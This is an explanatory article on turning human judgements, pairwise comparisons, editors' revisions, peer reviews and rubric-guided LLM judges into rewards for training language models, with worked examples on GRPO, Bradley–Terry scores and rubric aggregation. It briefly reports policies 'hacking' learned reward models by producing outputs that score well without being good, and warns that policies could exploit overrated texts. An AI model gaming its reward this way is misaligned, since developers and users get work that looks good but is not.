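# Human and rubric-based judgement of writing quality and usefulness as a reward for training language models

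## What is a reward based on judgement, and how does it differ from a deterministic check?

A language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, and developers train it in stages. It first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to requests, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model under training the *policy* and the score the *reward*. A short program can compute the reward for some goals, but it can't judge whether an essay is good, so that reward has to come from a person or from another language model standing in for one.

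Suppose a model is asked to write a reference article of about 3,000 words on tidal power, with sections on history, technology, cost and environmental effects, and links to sources. Researchers already set models similar tasks. In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe STORM, a system that researches a topic on the web, outlines an article and writes it in the style of Wikipedia. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write single sections of Wikipedia articles, given the article's title, the section heading and a target length.

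### How a score changes the model

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request yields a different article each time. Suppose the model writes four drafts on tidal power, which score 40, 50, 60 and 90 out of 100. A score of 60 is hard to judge in isolation, since some topics are harder than others and some scorers are stricter. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) therefore compares each draft with the others written for the same request. The average here is 60, so training makes the word choices of the 90-point draft more probable and those of the 40- and 50-point drafts less probable, and it leaves the 60-point draft alone.

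The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning whose experiments sampled 64 outputs for each question. The push that an output receives, its *advantage*, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

In the example the standard deviation is about 18.7, so the best draft gets +1.6 and the worst −1.1. Some later versions, including the one in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation. Either way, every word of a draft gets the same advantage. If the 90-point article has a fine history section and a muddled one on cost, both sections are reinforced equally, and training needs many more drafts to distinguish the two.

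Only score differences within the group affect training. Adding ten points to every draft has no effect, because the average also rises by ten, whereas adding ten points to only the longest draft teaches the model to write longer. When the drafts are all alike, the advantages shrink to zero and the model stops learning. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) tries to fix this by making the drafts in the group more varied.

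This arithmetic works the same way whether the scores come from a reward model, a fixed rule or a panel of editors. *DeepSeekMath* used a reward model, a separate model that learns from earlier verdicts to predict a score for new outputs.

### What a program can check

A *deterministic check* is a test that a program runs and that always returns the same verdict on the same text. It works well for mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with two such checks. For mathematical problems, the policy had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. A second check tested whether the policy had put its reasoning between the required tags. The reward was the plain sum of the two. The developers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because, in large training runs, they had seen policies "hack" them by finding outputs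 that scored well without being good. A final stage of training, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), kept the rules for reasoning but added learned preference scores for helpfulness and safety.

An article on tidal power has no boxed answer, but a program can still establish a good deal about it.

| What a program can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
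| The article has between 2,700 and 3,300 words | Whether the subject needed that many |
| Every link opens | Whether the page behind the link supports the sentence |
| Every quotation matches its source word for word | Whether the quotation is fair to its context |
| All four required sections are present | Whether a newcomer can follow them in that order |
| Sentences vary in length about as much as in human prose | Whether they are worth reading |

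Li and colleagues have used checks like the one in the last row. They wrote code that counts paragraphs, measures sentence length and its variation, and counts semicolons per hundred words, and they rewarded a model for staying close to human writing on such measures. In the row on links, the result stays fixed only if the program tests a saved copy of the web page, because the live page can disappear.

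Judgement and deterministic checks are easiest to confuse when measuring whether citations support the text. Shao and colleagues used a small language model to read the cited passages, and it found that they supported about 85% of the sentences in STORM's articles. This measure is a judgement, even though it is expressed as a percentage, because it depends on the model's reading of what a passage implies. Experienced Wikipedia editors, scoring the articles from 1 to 7, gave STORM an average of 3.80 for verifiability, no better than the 3.85 of a simpler system, although they clearly preferred STORM's organisation. In the cases where editors preferred the simpler system, the researchers traced the low verifiability marks to articles that joined pieces of information in ways no source did, a fault that a test for working links would miss.

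### What judgement adds

A *judged reward* is a reward based on the judgement of a person or a language model. An editor may score a draft directly, or a reward model may predict how editors would judge it. A language model may also score the draft as an LLM judge, often using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

Judgements of articles might make a model better at writing them even if the judge writes no better than the model. The usual argument is that recognising a good text is easier than producing one. Motwani and colleagues call this the generation-verification gap and define it in a way that can be tested. A model writes N texts for one request, compares them in pairs, and keeps the one that wins most often. The gap exists if, for some N, the expected quality of the text it keeps is higher than that of a single attempt. When they tested two small models on short stories,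 the self-chosen stories beat single attempts more than half the time from N = 2 upwards. The advantage grew with N and was larger for the larger model.

GPT-5.2, a stronger language model, was the judge in that test, so the result shows only that small models and a large one agree about stories more often than chance. There is some evidence that people agree with them too. After one of the small models was trained on its own comparisons, with a method that introduced the criteria one at a time, people preferred it to its untrained version in 70.5% of comparisons.

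### Quality, usefulness and taste

People who want to reward "good writing" may mean several things by it. One is *editorial quality*, which is how accurate, relevant, complete, well organised and clearly written an article is. Shao and colleagues drew on Wikipedia's criteria to divide it into interest, organisation, relevance, coverage and verifiability, and had editors score each separately.

*Usefulness* is how far the article helps a particular reader do what they came to do. It can't be judged from the text alone, because the same page on tidal power may help a school pupil writing an essay but not an engineer comparing turbine designs.

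*Taste* is the hardest to define. anruigu (2026), a researcher who works on the later stages of model training, first defined it as "good judgment of vibes" and later as "scalable subjective supervision". The second phrase describes a task more than the ability needed to do it. A workable definition of taste is a judge's ability to tell better from worse where no written criterion settles the matter. For example, when two articles satisfy every item on an editor's list, a reader with taste can still say which is worth finishing.

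People can easily like a text that isn't useful to them. A lively article full of stories about stubborn engineers may please everyone who opens it without mentioning what a tidal power station costs, while a dull page of tables may give a planner exactly the figure she needs. If judges are asked which they prefer, the reward will favour the article, and it won't train the policy to find out about costs.

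Quality and usefulness diverged in the STORM study. Its ten editors found the generated articles less informative than actual Wikipedia pages, and seven complained of an emotional or biased tone. Yet all ten agreed that the system could help them prepare to write, and eight thought it would help them edit an article on a new topic. Ten editors is a small sample, though, and they rated how much the system helps people who write encyclopaedia articles, which may be a poor guide to how much it helps people who read them.

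### The same verdict and the right verdict

*Reliability* is the tendency of a measurement to give the same result when repeated. *Validity* is how well the measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes both ideas from the social sciences and applies them to LLM judges. It links reliability to random error, which scatters repeated scores, and validity to systematic error, which pushes scores in the same direction each time.

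A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a program that scores articles by counting their words will always give the same article the same score, but that score doesn't measure whether the article is useful. Judged scores can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues took well-regarded research papers, removed one section from each, and had a language model write a replacement of similar length. They then had a model draw up rubrics for the missing sections and an LLM judge score both versions against them. The judge scored the model's version above the original 100% of the time. If the originals were better, as Li and colleagues assume because experts wrote them and the papers were picked for their quality, the judge was consistently wrong.

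In the opposite case, nine editors score the tidal power article anywhere from 55 to 85, scattered evenly around the correct score of 70. No single score is reliable, but the average is close to right. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) found a similar scatter when Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same story several times, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. If the errors are independent, averaging nine gradings would reduce this to about 1.5. The experiment could not show whether the average would be the right score, because it used Opus in place of a human expert and treated its score as the truth.

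Averaging removes scatter but leaves any shared bias unchanged, which is why textbooks treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) follows the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a score. The same score can therefore be valid for one use and invalid for another. A word count, for example, is valid for checking whether an article keeps to its limit, but not for measuring its quality.

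A deterministic check is reliable by construction, but it may not test what people want. A judged reward can target that directly, though its scores are not perfectly reliable and need evidence to show that they are valid.

The argument can go wrong before anyone has scored anything. Chehbouni and colleagues set out four levels between an idea and a number: the broad concept, the precise definition a researcher adopts, the scoring procedure, and the scores. For the tidal power article, these might be usefulness, a newcomer's ability to answer five questions after reading, the instructions given to a judge, and a mark out of 100. Slips between levels are common. In SummEval, a much-used collection of human ratings of summaries, annotators saw five summaries side by side and rated the fluency of each from 1 to 5. Three later studies tested LLM judges on the same collection and also reported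 results for "fluency", but they changed the scale or how summaries were compared. One of them gave the judge no definition of fluency, and another mixed in "disfluency", a disorder of speech.

### Why laboratories want judged rewards

Training on checkable rewards has worked very well on tasks whose answers can be checked. Li and colleagues describe the results on some of these tasks as superhuman, but call the writing of current models weak. They worry that the current focus on mathematics and code does little for how models communicate and may even make it worse. Motwani and colleagues also see the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks widening. They cite Chatterji and colleagues (2025) for the figure that open-ended tasks make up 56.4% of real use.

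*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that openly available models trained to reason on mathematical problems did worse than ordinary instruction-following models on WildBench, a test made up of varied user requests. This suggests that learning to reason about mathematics does not improve writing as a by-product, and that writing seems to need its own reward.

Several tasks that matter more than email also need a reward based on judgement. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends reinforcement learning to questions in medicine and science, where a good answer has to satisfy many criteria and few of them reduce to right or wrong. Ye and Benton call tasks such as diplomacy, moral philosophy and AI safety research "fuzzy". They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments.

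Training directly on the scores of their stand-in expert used on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. A human editor who needed ten minutes for each thousand-word story would take more than 16,000 hours to grade that many.

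## How do people's ratings, comparisons, edits and reviews become a reward?

Developers collect a few thousand human judgements and train a reward model on them so that people don't have to grade every draft. The judgements may be marks out of ten, choices between two drafts, corrections, or reviews and votes that people produced for other reasons.

### Ratings

Suppose three editors mark a draft on tidal power 5, 7 and 9 out of 10. The developers pair the draft with its average mark of 7 and do the same for thousands of other drafts. The reward model is a language model that takes a draft and outputs one number. If it outputs 5.5 for this draft, the error is 1.5. Training uses ordinary regression, adjusting the model to reduce the average squared error across all the drafts.

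The mean rating minimises expected squared error, so if half the editors give a technical article 4 and the other half give it 8, the model does best by predicting 6, which no editor gave. Averaging assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. An editor who never gives more than 7 lowers the average scores of the drafts she reads. Subtracting each editor's own average corrects for this, but only if the editors have read drafts of similar quality. Regression also treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, which the editors may not have intended.

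### Comparisons

A strict editor and a lenient one can still agree on which of two drafts is better, so many developers ask for choices instead of marks. They then need a way to turn choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each text a score r and assumes that the chance of one text beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

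P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If 71% of editors prefer draft A, the formula gives a score gap of ln(0.71/0.29), or about 0.90.

In practice most pairs get only one or a few verdicts, so developers don't solve for each gap separately. The reward model scores both drafts, the formula converts the difference into a probability, and training reduces the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

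loss = −log P(preferred draft beats the other)

In the 71% example, a model that gives both drafts the same score has an average loss of 0.69. A gap of 0.90 lowers the loss to 0.60, its minimum. A gap of 3 raises it to 0.92, because the model then gives A a 95% chance of being chosen, and the 29% of editors who chose B each add a large loss.

The gap between A's and B's scores reflects how many people prefer A, but is a poor measure of how strongly they prefer it. A gets the same lead whether 71% of editors find it very slightly smoother than B or 71% find B unreadable. Under the model, if A beats B 71% of the time and B beats C 71% of the time, A should beat C about 86% of the time, but this prediction can fail. When readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit their choices.

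Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, since adding ten to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. This does no harm in group-relative training, which subtracts the group's average, but it means the winner of a comparison may still be bad writing. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) raise this objection in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* and point out that annotators usually can't answer "neither".

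### Edits

Their alternative was to learn from corrections. They used 1,282 paragraphs, each 150 to 400 words long. Language models had drafted the paragraphs, and students on Master of Fine Arts writing programmes had revised them, making about eight changes to each. An edited paragraph is presumably better than the original, so each original and its edited version can serve as a comparison. Both versions also have a quality score from 1 to 10. In one example, a paragraph about waiting in a car during a storm rose from 3.3 to 7.0 after an editor cut most of its similes and explanations of feelings.

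Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs and kept the others for tuning and testing. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model could not succeed by favouring the first paragraph. One version of their small model learned from comparisons, another from marks, and a third from both. They tested how often each version agreed with 4,729 existing judgements from five collections. Comparisons alone gave 67.7% accuracy, marks alone 73.4%, and the two together 74.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

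The results of the best model varied a good deal between the collections:

| Collection | What it compares | Where the verdict comes from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published fiction and machine imitations of it | The published version counts as better | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | Short stories by people and by models | Three experts | 80.6% |
| LAMP-test | Machine drafts and edited versions of them | Three professional writers | 72.6% |
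| Style Mimic | Well-known authors and students imitating them | The author's version counts as better | 67.3% |
| LM Arena | Answers from two language models | Votes by members of the public | 51.0% |

The 74.3% is the plain average of these five figures. Counting every pair equally would lower it to about 70%, because LM Arena is the largest collection. The near-perfect result on Synthetic Mirror may only show that the reward model recognised machine-written text, since a commercial detector of such text scored 100% there.

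A test with nine professional writers is better evidence. The researchers had two language models write 100 short pieces of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and had an editing model produce 20 revisions of each. The writers ranked the original, a random revision and the revision that the reward model scored highest. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the original. The writers' preferences agreed with the reward model's scores 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point.

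A reward is more useful if larger score gaps correspond to stronger preferences, and here they did. When two scores were within half a point, an individual writer had only a 55% chance of preferring the higher-scoring text. When the gap was more than three points, the chance was 80%. An 80% preference corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.39, so points on the ten-point scale are not interchangeable with Bradley–Terry units.

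The model had learned mostly from faults that editors remove from machine prose, so it had learned little about excellent human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 by Master of Fine Arts students who had published in literary magazines, each scored 7.5. They based these scores on the writers' standing, not on readers' ratings. The scores are a reasonable guess, but a model trained on them learns to predict reputation as well as quality.

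The study used its reward to choose between finished revisions, not to train a writing model. A policy in training has many more chances to produce texts that the reward model overrates.

### A reward model for stories

The reward model in *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reads the story so far, an outline and two possible continuations. It writes an analysis of plot, character and originality before it chooses between the continuations.

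To build it, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial language model, to analyse and judge pairs of stories in both orders. They kept about 1,400 analyses whose verdicts were the same in both orders and matched the human label, and trained their own model to imitate them. They then trained it further with GRPO on the remaining pairs and on new pairs that had received the same verdict from several language models. The reward was +1 when the model's choice matched the label and −1 when it didn't.

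It is unclear how much the screenwriters' taste shaped this model, because the main text reports that professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 of the training pairs, but an appendix attributes the training preferences to language models such as Gemini. For the test set, expert screenwriters read 500 pairs of stories, chose the better one in each and wrote down their reasons. The largest version of the reward model matched their choices 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry reward model built on the same base.

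Li, Lei and colleagues used a reward model that compares two stories, so they had to convert its preferences into a reward for each story. For each prompt, the policy wrote a group of stories, and the researchers picked one at random as the reference. Every other story got +1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. This method needs only seven comparisons for a group of eight, but it is crude. If the reference is the best story in the group, the other seven all get −1 and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

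On 300 new prompts, human annotators still preferred the trained policy's stories to those of its starting version in 72.4% of comparisons and preferred the starting version's in 17.5%. The rest were ties. They preferred the trained policy's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and Gemini's in 25.4%. The most informative comparison changed only the reward model. The policy trained with the reasoning reward model won 62.7% of the time against the one trained with the Bradley–Terry model. But that Bradley–Terry model was barely more accurate than chance, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

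### Paying for reasons as well as verdicts

The screenwriters' written reasons show how much information a choice alone leaves out. A reward model can also pick the right text for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. A human expert preferred response B, partly because response A left out the game's name and ran over the limit. The model o3-mini also chose B, but its explanation listed the emoji and layout as strengths and included none of the expert's four reasons. The explanation from o3, a stronger model, included three of them.

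To train a better judge, Wang and colleagues used comparisons in which annotators had explained their choices. A language model broke each explanation into separate reasons. The judge then listed its own reasons in order of importance, and another language model matched them one to one with the annotators' reasons. If the judge's verdict was wrong, the reward was zero. If it was right, the reward depended on how many of the annotators' reasons the judge had found and how high it had ranked them.

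Suppose the annotator gave four reasons, and the first and third reasons on the judge's list match two of them. The share of the judge's reasons that are correct is 1 counting down to the first place and 2/3 counting down to the third. Adding these shares and dividing by the annotator's four reasons gives 0.42. If the same two matches were in fourth and fifth place, the result would be 0.16. If the judge's verdict is wrong, the reward is zero regardless of its reasons.

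When the researchers used this judge as a reward model, they measured a 7% improvement in creative writing on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests. A language model judges the responses in that benchmark, so the gain doesn't show that human readers would notice a difference.

### Peer review

Academic reviewers write long reviews and give scores as part of their normal work. Some machine-learning conferences publish both, which gives developers a large supply of expert opinion at no extra cost.

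*ProReviewer* (2026) describes a language model trained to write such reviews. Its data come from ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and include reviewers' comments, their confidence and their overall ratings from 1 to 10. Because authors may revise a paper after seeing the reviews, the researchers matched each first submission with its original ratings. Part of the reward depends on how well the model's overall rating agrees with the human ones. A later training stage adds an LLM judge's rating of the review's technical depth and grounding in the paper, which counts twice as much as agreement with the human ratings.

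*REM-CTX* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to review papers, with 234 papers from computer science, biology and the physical sciences, each with human reviews. The reward adds four parts with equal weight: the review's quality, its format, its correspondence to information about the paper's figures, and its correspondence to information about the paper's novelty.

Both systems reward a model for reviewing well. To reward a writing model, the trained reviewer would also have to score that model's drafts. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) comes closer, because it trains a model to score scientific text. The model reads a set of evaluation principles, reasons about the text and gives a score, and its reward depends on whether the score is correct and properly formatted. In a second stage, the model reconsiders its answer. It gets the highest reward for correcting a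 wrong score and a heavy penalty for changing a correct one.

The marks in all such data may measure something other than writing quality. A reviewer who gives a paper 8 out of 10 may be impressed by its experiments and indifferent to its prose. A policy that learns from those marks could raise its score by making bolder claims without writing more clearly. Acceptance decisions would be a worse label for writing quality, because they reduce several reviews to a yes or no and also depend on how many papers a conference has room for. Written comments are more promising, since a complaint that the methods section is hard to follow can at least be separated from a complaint about the sample size.

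### Votes, thumbs and accepted edits

Editors and reviewers can't easily tell whether a text helped its reader, so developers can also look for evidence in how people use a system.

Votes are the easiest to convert into a reward. On LM Arena, a public website, visitors enter a request, read answers from two language models and vote for one. Each vote is a comparison, so it can be used directly to fit a Bradley–Terry model. The vote records which answer a visitor preferred on reading it, which may be well before they have tried to use either. Chakrabarty and colleagues also had to filter the votes. They first selected 7,981 as creative writing, found that many didn't fit that description, and kept only 1,959.

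Their reward model agreed with these votes 51% of the time, which has at least two possible explanations. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the votes reflect broader and possibly noisier judgements. Or the public may want something different from what trained writers want, in which case the votes would be good evidence about the public. None of the systems the researchers tested agreed with the votes more than 60% of the time, which fits either explanation.

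A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button gives a yes or no for a single answer. A reward model can learn to predict the probability of a thumbs-up, which then serves as the reward. The clicks come only from people who chose to react, and most people may never press the button. A pupil might give a thumbs-up to a clear explanation of tidal power in the evening and learn in class the next morning that a figure was wrong. Her thumbs-up stays in the data unless she goes back to change it.

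Accepted edits are closer to actual use. If a writing assistant suggests a new sentence and the writer keeps it, developers can treat the new version as preferred to the old one, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with their editors' revisions. But the writer may have accepted the change because it was good enough or because she was in a hurry. Checking whether the sentence is still in the version she sends would give better evidence, though it wouldn't show whether the recipient found it useful.

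### Who the raters are

Expert judgement now has its own job market. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *As Hollywood jobs dry up, workers are quietly training AI models* that writers, editors and executives are taking such work to make ends meet, and that the pay is unstable. Mercor, one of the larger recruiters, finds specialists for AI companies. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, it hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

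Robin Palmer, a screenwriter and author, spends 30 hours a week on this work through Mercor. In CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, she compares the models to students and describes checking their stories for structure, characterisation and clumsy transitions. A reward model built on her verdicts would have to learn these editorial criteria from her choices or comments. Job advertisements usually don't name the AI developer, and workers sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders can rarely find out whose judgements helped train a particular model.

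Journalists' experiences vary more. The Reuters Institute interviewed four freelancers for *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. Khaleda Khan, who worked for xAI on its chatbot Grok, corrected unnatural phrasing and traced invented facts to their origin. Bettina Blass wrote rules that taught a German news tool to put the most important information first. Darius Osborne mainly checked machine-made videos and prompts for Meta and felt he wasn't using his journalistic skills at all. Bisma Farooq labelled data and identified languages. Khan and Osborne earned more than they had in journalism, while Blass and Farooq earned less.

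Some companies select raters very narrowly. In an advertisement reported by Mint, xAI asked fiction writers for a contract with a major publisher, sales of more than 50,000 copies, or screen credits on a platform such as Netflix or HBO. Journalists needed at least five years' experience and bylines in major outlets. Poets had to have mastered forms such as the sonnet and the villanelle, and xAI told those who had published mainly free verse not to apply. Criteria like these affect the reward, since a panel of sonnet writers may well prefer different poems from a panel of free-verse poets.

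Mercor says it pays an average of $105 an hour across all fields. Generalists who review and annotate output earn $50 an hour, and poets can earn up to $150. Contractors have to install time-tracking software, partly because the company has caught some of them using AI to write their critiques. At the average rate, having people grade 100,000 short stories at ten minutes each would cost about $1.75 million. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their nine writers $100 for every ten sets of three texts, or about $3,000 for the whole test.

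## How does a rubric become a reward?

An editor can write a rubric, which is a list of what she would look for in a draft, and have a language model use it to check 100,000 drafts she couldn't read herself. In Rubrics as Rewards, Gunjal and colleagues turned rubrics into rewards for questions in medicine and science, with a new rubric for every question.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The rubric has separate criteria for applying the formula correctly, recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and explaining why the first dose is only partial. A judge with little medical knowledge can check for these points, but it would struggle with an instruction to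 reward sound medical advice.

Each criterion is labeled essential, important, optional, or pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). Language models wrote the rubrics, which average 7.5 criteria per question.

### Combining the verdicts

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of getting from a rubric to a single number. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all of them:

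r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The division keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. In the experiments, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The researchers worded pitfalls positively, so an answer earned the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.

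In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric, including its labels, and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The researchers don't have to choose numerical weights, but they can't see how the judge weighed the criteria.

Suppose an editor wants three things from an article on tidal power: the cost of the electricity (weight 5), the effects on wildlife (weight 3) and definitions of technical terms (weight 2). Under explicit aggregation, four drafts score as follows.

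| Draft | Cost (5) | Wildlife (3) | Definitions (2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 0.5 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | 0.7 |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | 0.8 |

Drafts A and B get the same reward, although a planner can find the cost of the electricity only in A. If they were the only two drafts in the group, the policy would learn nothing from them.

A single wrong verdict can also reverse the order of two drafts. D should beat C by 0.8 to 0.7, but if the judge overlooks D's paragraph on wildlife, D loses 0.3 and scores only 0.5. If the group contains only these two drafts, dividing by the standard deviation turns any gap into advantages of +1 and −1, so training would favour C as strongly as it should have favoured D.

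Implicit aggregation might avoid both problems. The judge could decide that an article without a cost figure is no use to a planner and prefer A to B, and one overlooked paragraph needn't remove three-tenths of the reward. But it also produces ties, because with only ten possible marks, some answers in a group of 16 must get the same mark.

### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on about 20,000 questions in each field. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the model. For comparison, they trained other copies with a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer, or four generic criteria used for every question.

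The medical policies were tested on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Implicit aggregation did best overall, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over the judge that had no rubric. Its advantage over the judge with a reference answer was small. Generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question, which suggests that a single house style guide may not work well for training a model to write.

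The smaller gain, on multiple-choice questions, is probably the better evidence, because whether those answers are right doesn't depend on who marks them. GPT-4o-mini judged the medical policies' answers on HealthBench, as it had in training.

The choice of weights seems to matter less than the range of criteria. In a further test on HealthBench, a policy trained only on essential criteria scored 34.9%, while one trained on full rubrics scored 37.2%. A policy trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gaps of about a point mean little, because apparently the same set-up scored 35.9% in another experiment.

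Rubrics also made some weak judges more useful. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the trained policy scored 22.0% without rubrics and 26.7% with them. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 25.3% and 27.9%. But with a 14-billion-parameter judge, rubrics raised the policy's score by only 0.1 points.

### Criteria as exam questions

If every draft defines its technical terms, a criterion that checks for definitions adds the same amount to every reward and doesn't help separate the drafts. This happens often. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that 52.3% to 80.5% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group, depending on the data and the model.

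Their alternative to the weighted sum comes from the statistics of examinations. Item response theory distinguishes how difficult a question is from how well it discriminates, meaning how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with the candidate's ability. Yazdani and colleagues treat each draft as a candidate and each criterion as a question:

P(draft meets criterion j) = Φ(a_j(z − b_j))

Here z is the draft's quality, b_j is the criterion's difficulty and a_j its discrimination. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A draft whose quality equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The reward is the quality that best explains the whole set of verdicts:

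r = the value of z that maximises Σ log P(verdict on j, given z) − z² / 2σ²

The last term comes from assuming that quality is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. Without that term, a draft that met every criterion would get an infinite reward.

For the tidal power drafts, suppose that all three criteria discriminate equally well (a = 1), that σ = 1, and that the difficulties are −1 for cost, 0 for wildlife and 1 for definitions. Draft A, which meets only the easiest criterion, gets a reward of −0.34. Draft B, which meets only the two harder ones, gets 0.25, so the drafts are no longer tied.

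The editor gave cost half of the total weight, so she might well have preferred A. The new reward ignores her weights and depends on how much each verdict reveals about overall quality. That makes sense only if a single underlying quality drives all the verdicts, but a draft can easily be strong on cost and weak on wildlife. Yazdani and colleagues limit the method to rubrics whose criteria share one target, and they suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need several quality scales.

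A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the question and the criterion's wording, and it continues to train on new verdicts as the policy improves.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B on four collections of rubrics with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The resulting policy met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on the weighted sum. On two other base models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had a single training run, so the 1.7-point difference could be partly due to chance. A simpler method, which keeps the weighted sum but gives more weight to criteria that distinguish the current drafts from one another, achieved about half the gain.

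The evidence on wrong verdicts is also mixed. The researchers deliberately corrupted some verdicts and measured how much the advantages changed. When the errors fell on particular criteria, the advantages changed less under a version of their method fitted to each rubric than under a simple count of the criteria met. Counting did slightly better when errors fell evenly on all criteria or favoured long answers.

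The savings in judging and training time are more convincing. The same model of difficulty and discrimination can predict which criteria would reveal most about the current drafts, so the judge can check those first. A policy trained with the judge checking only half of the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the weighted sum of all the criteria. On the two collections where the researchers measured time, checking half the criteria shortened each training step by about a quarter.

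### Where the criteria come from

Gunjal and colleagues compared HealthBench's physician-written rubrics with rubrics written by a language model. They trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on another 1,000.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
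| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

When a model was shown a good reference answer, it wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' rubrics. Without the reference, its rubrics worked hardly better than having the judge compare answers directly. GPT-4o, a stronger rubric writer, recovered most of the loss, reaching 34.2% without a reference.

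Reference answers suit medicine better than editorial work. An existing encyclopaedia article on tidal power could serve as a reference answer, but a rubric based on it might penalise an equally good article that organised the subject differently. Some researchers fit rubrics to a whole body of expert writing instead.

Criteria can also come from people's choices between answers. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues gave a language model a request with a preferred and a rejected answer, and had it write criteria that explained the preference. In one case, a user wanted the negative form of a sentence about being delighted to hear from someone. The preferred answer denied the delight, while the rejected one denied hearing from the person. The model wrote a "hard rule" that the sentence must be negative, and "principles", including preserving the original meaning. Both answers satisfy the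 rule, so only the principle explains the preference.

The researchers then had the model judge each pair again using its own rubric, and they discarded rubrics that led it to the wrong answer. On the remaining data, they trained one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. The larger version of this system averaged 70.1 across a set of benchmarks for judges, compared with 61.7 for the best existing open judge of similar size. The same base model averaged 57.7 when it was only prompted to write and apply rubrics, so the training accounts for the improvement.

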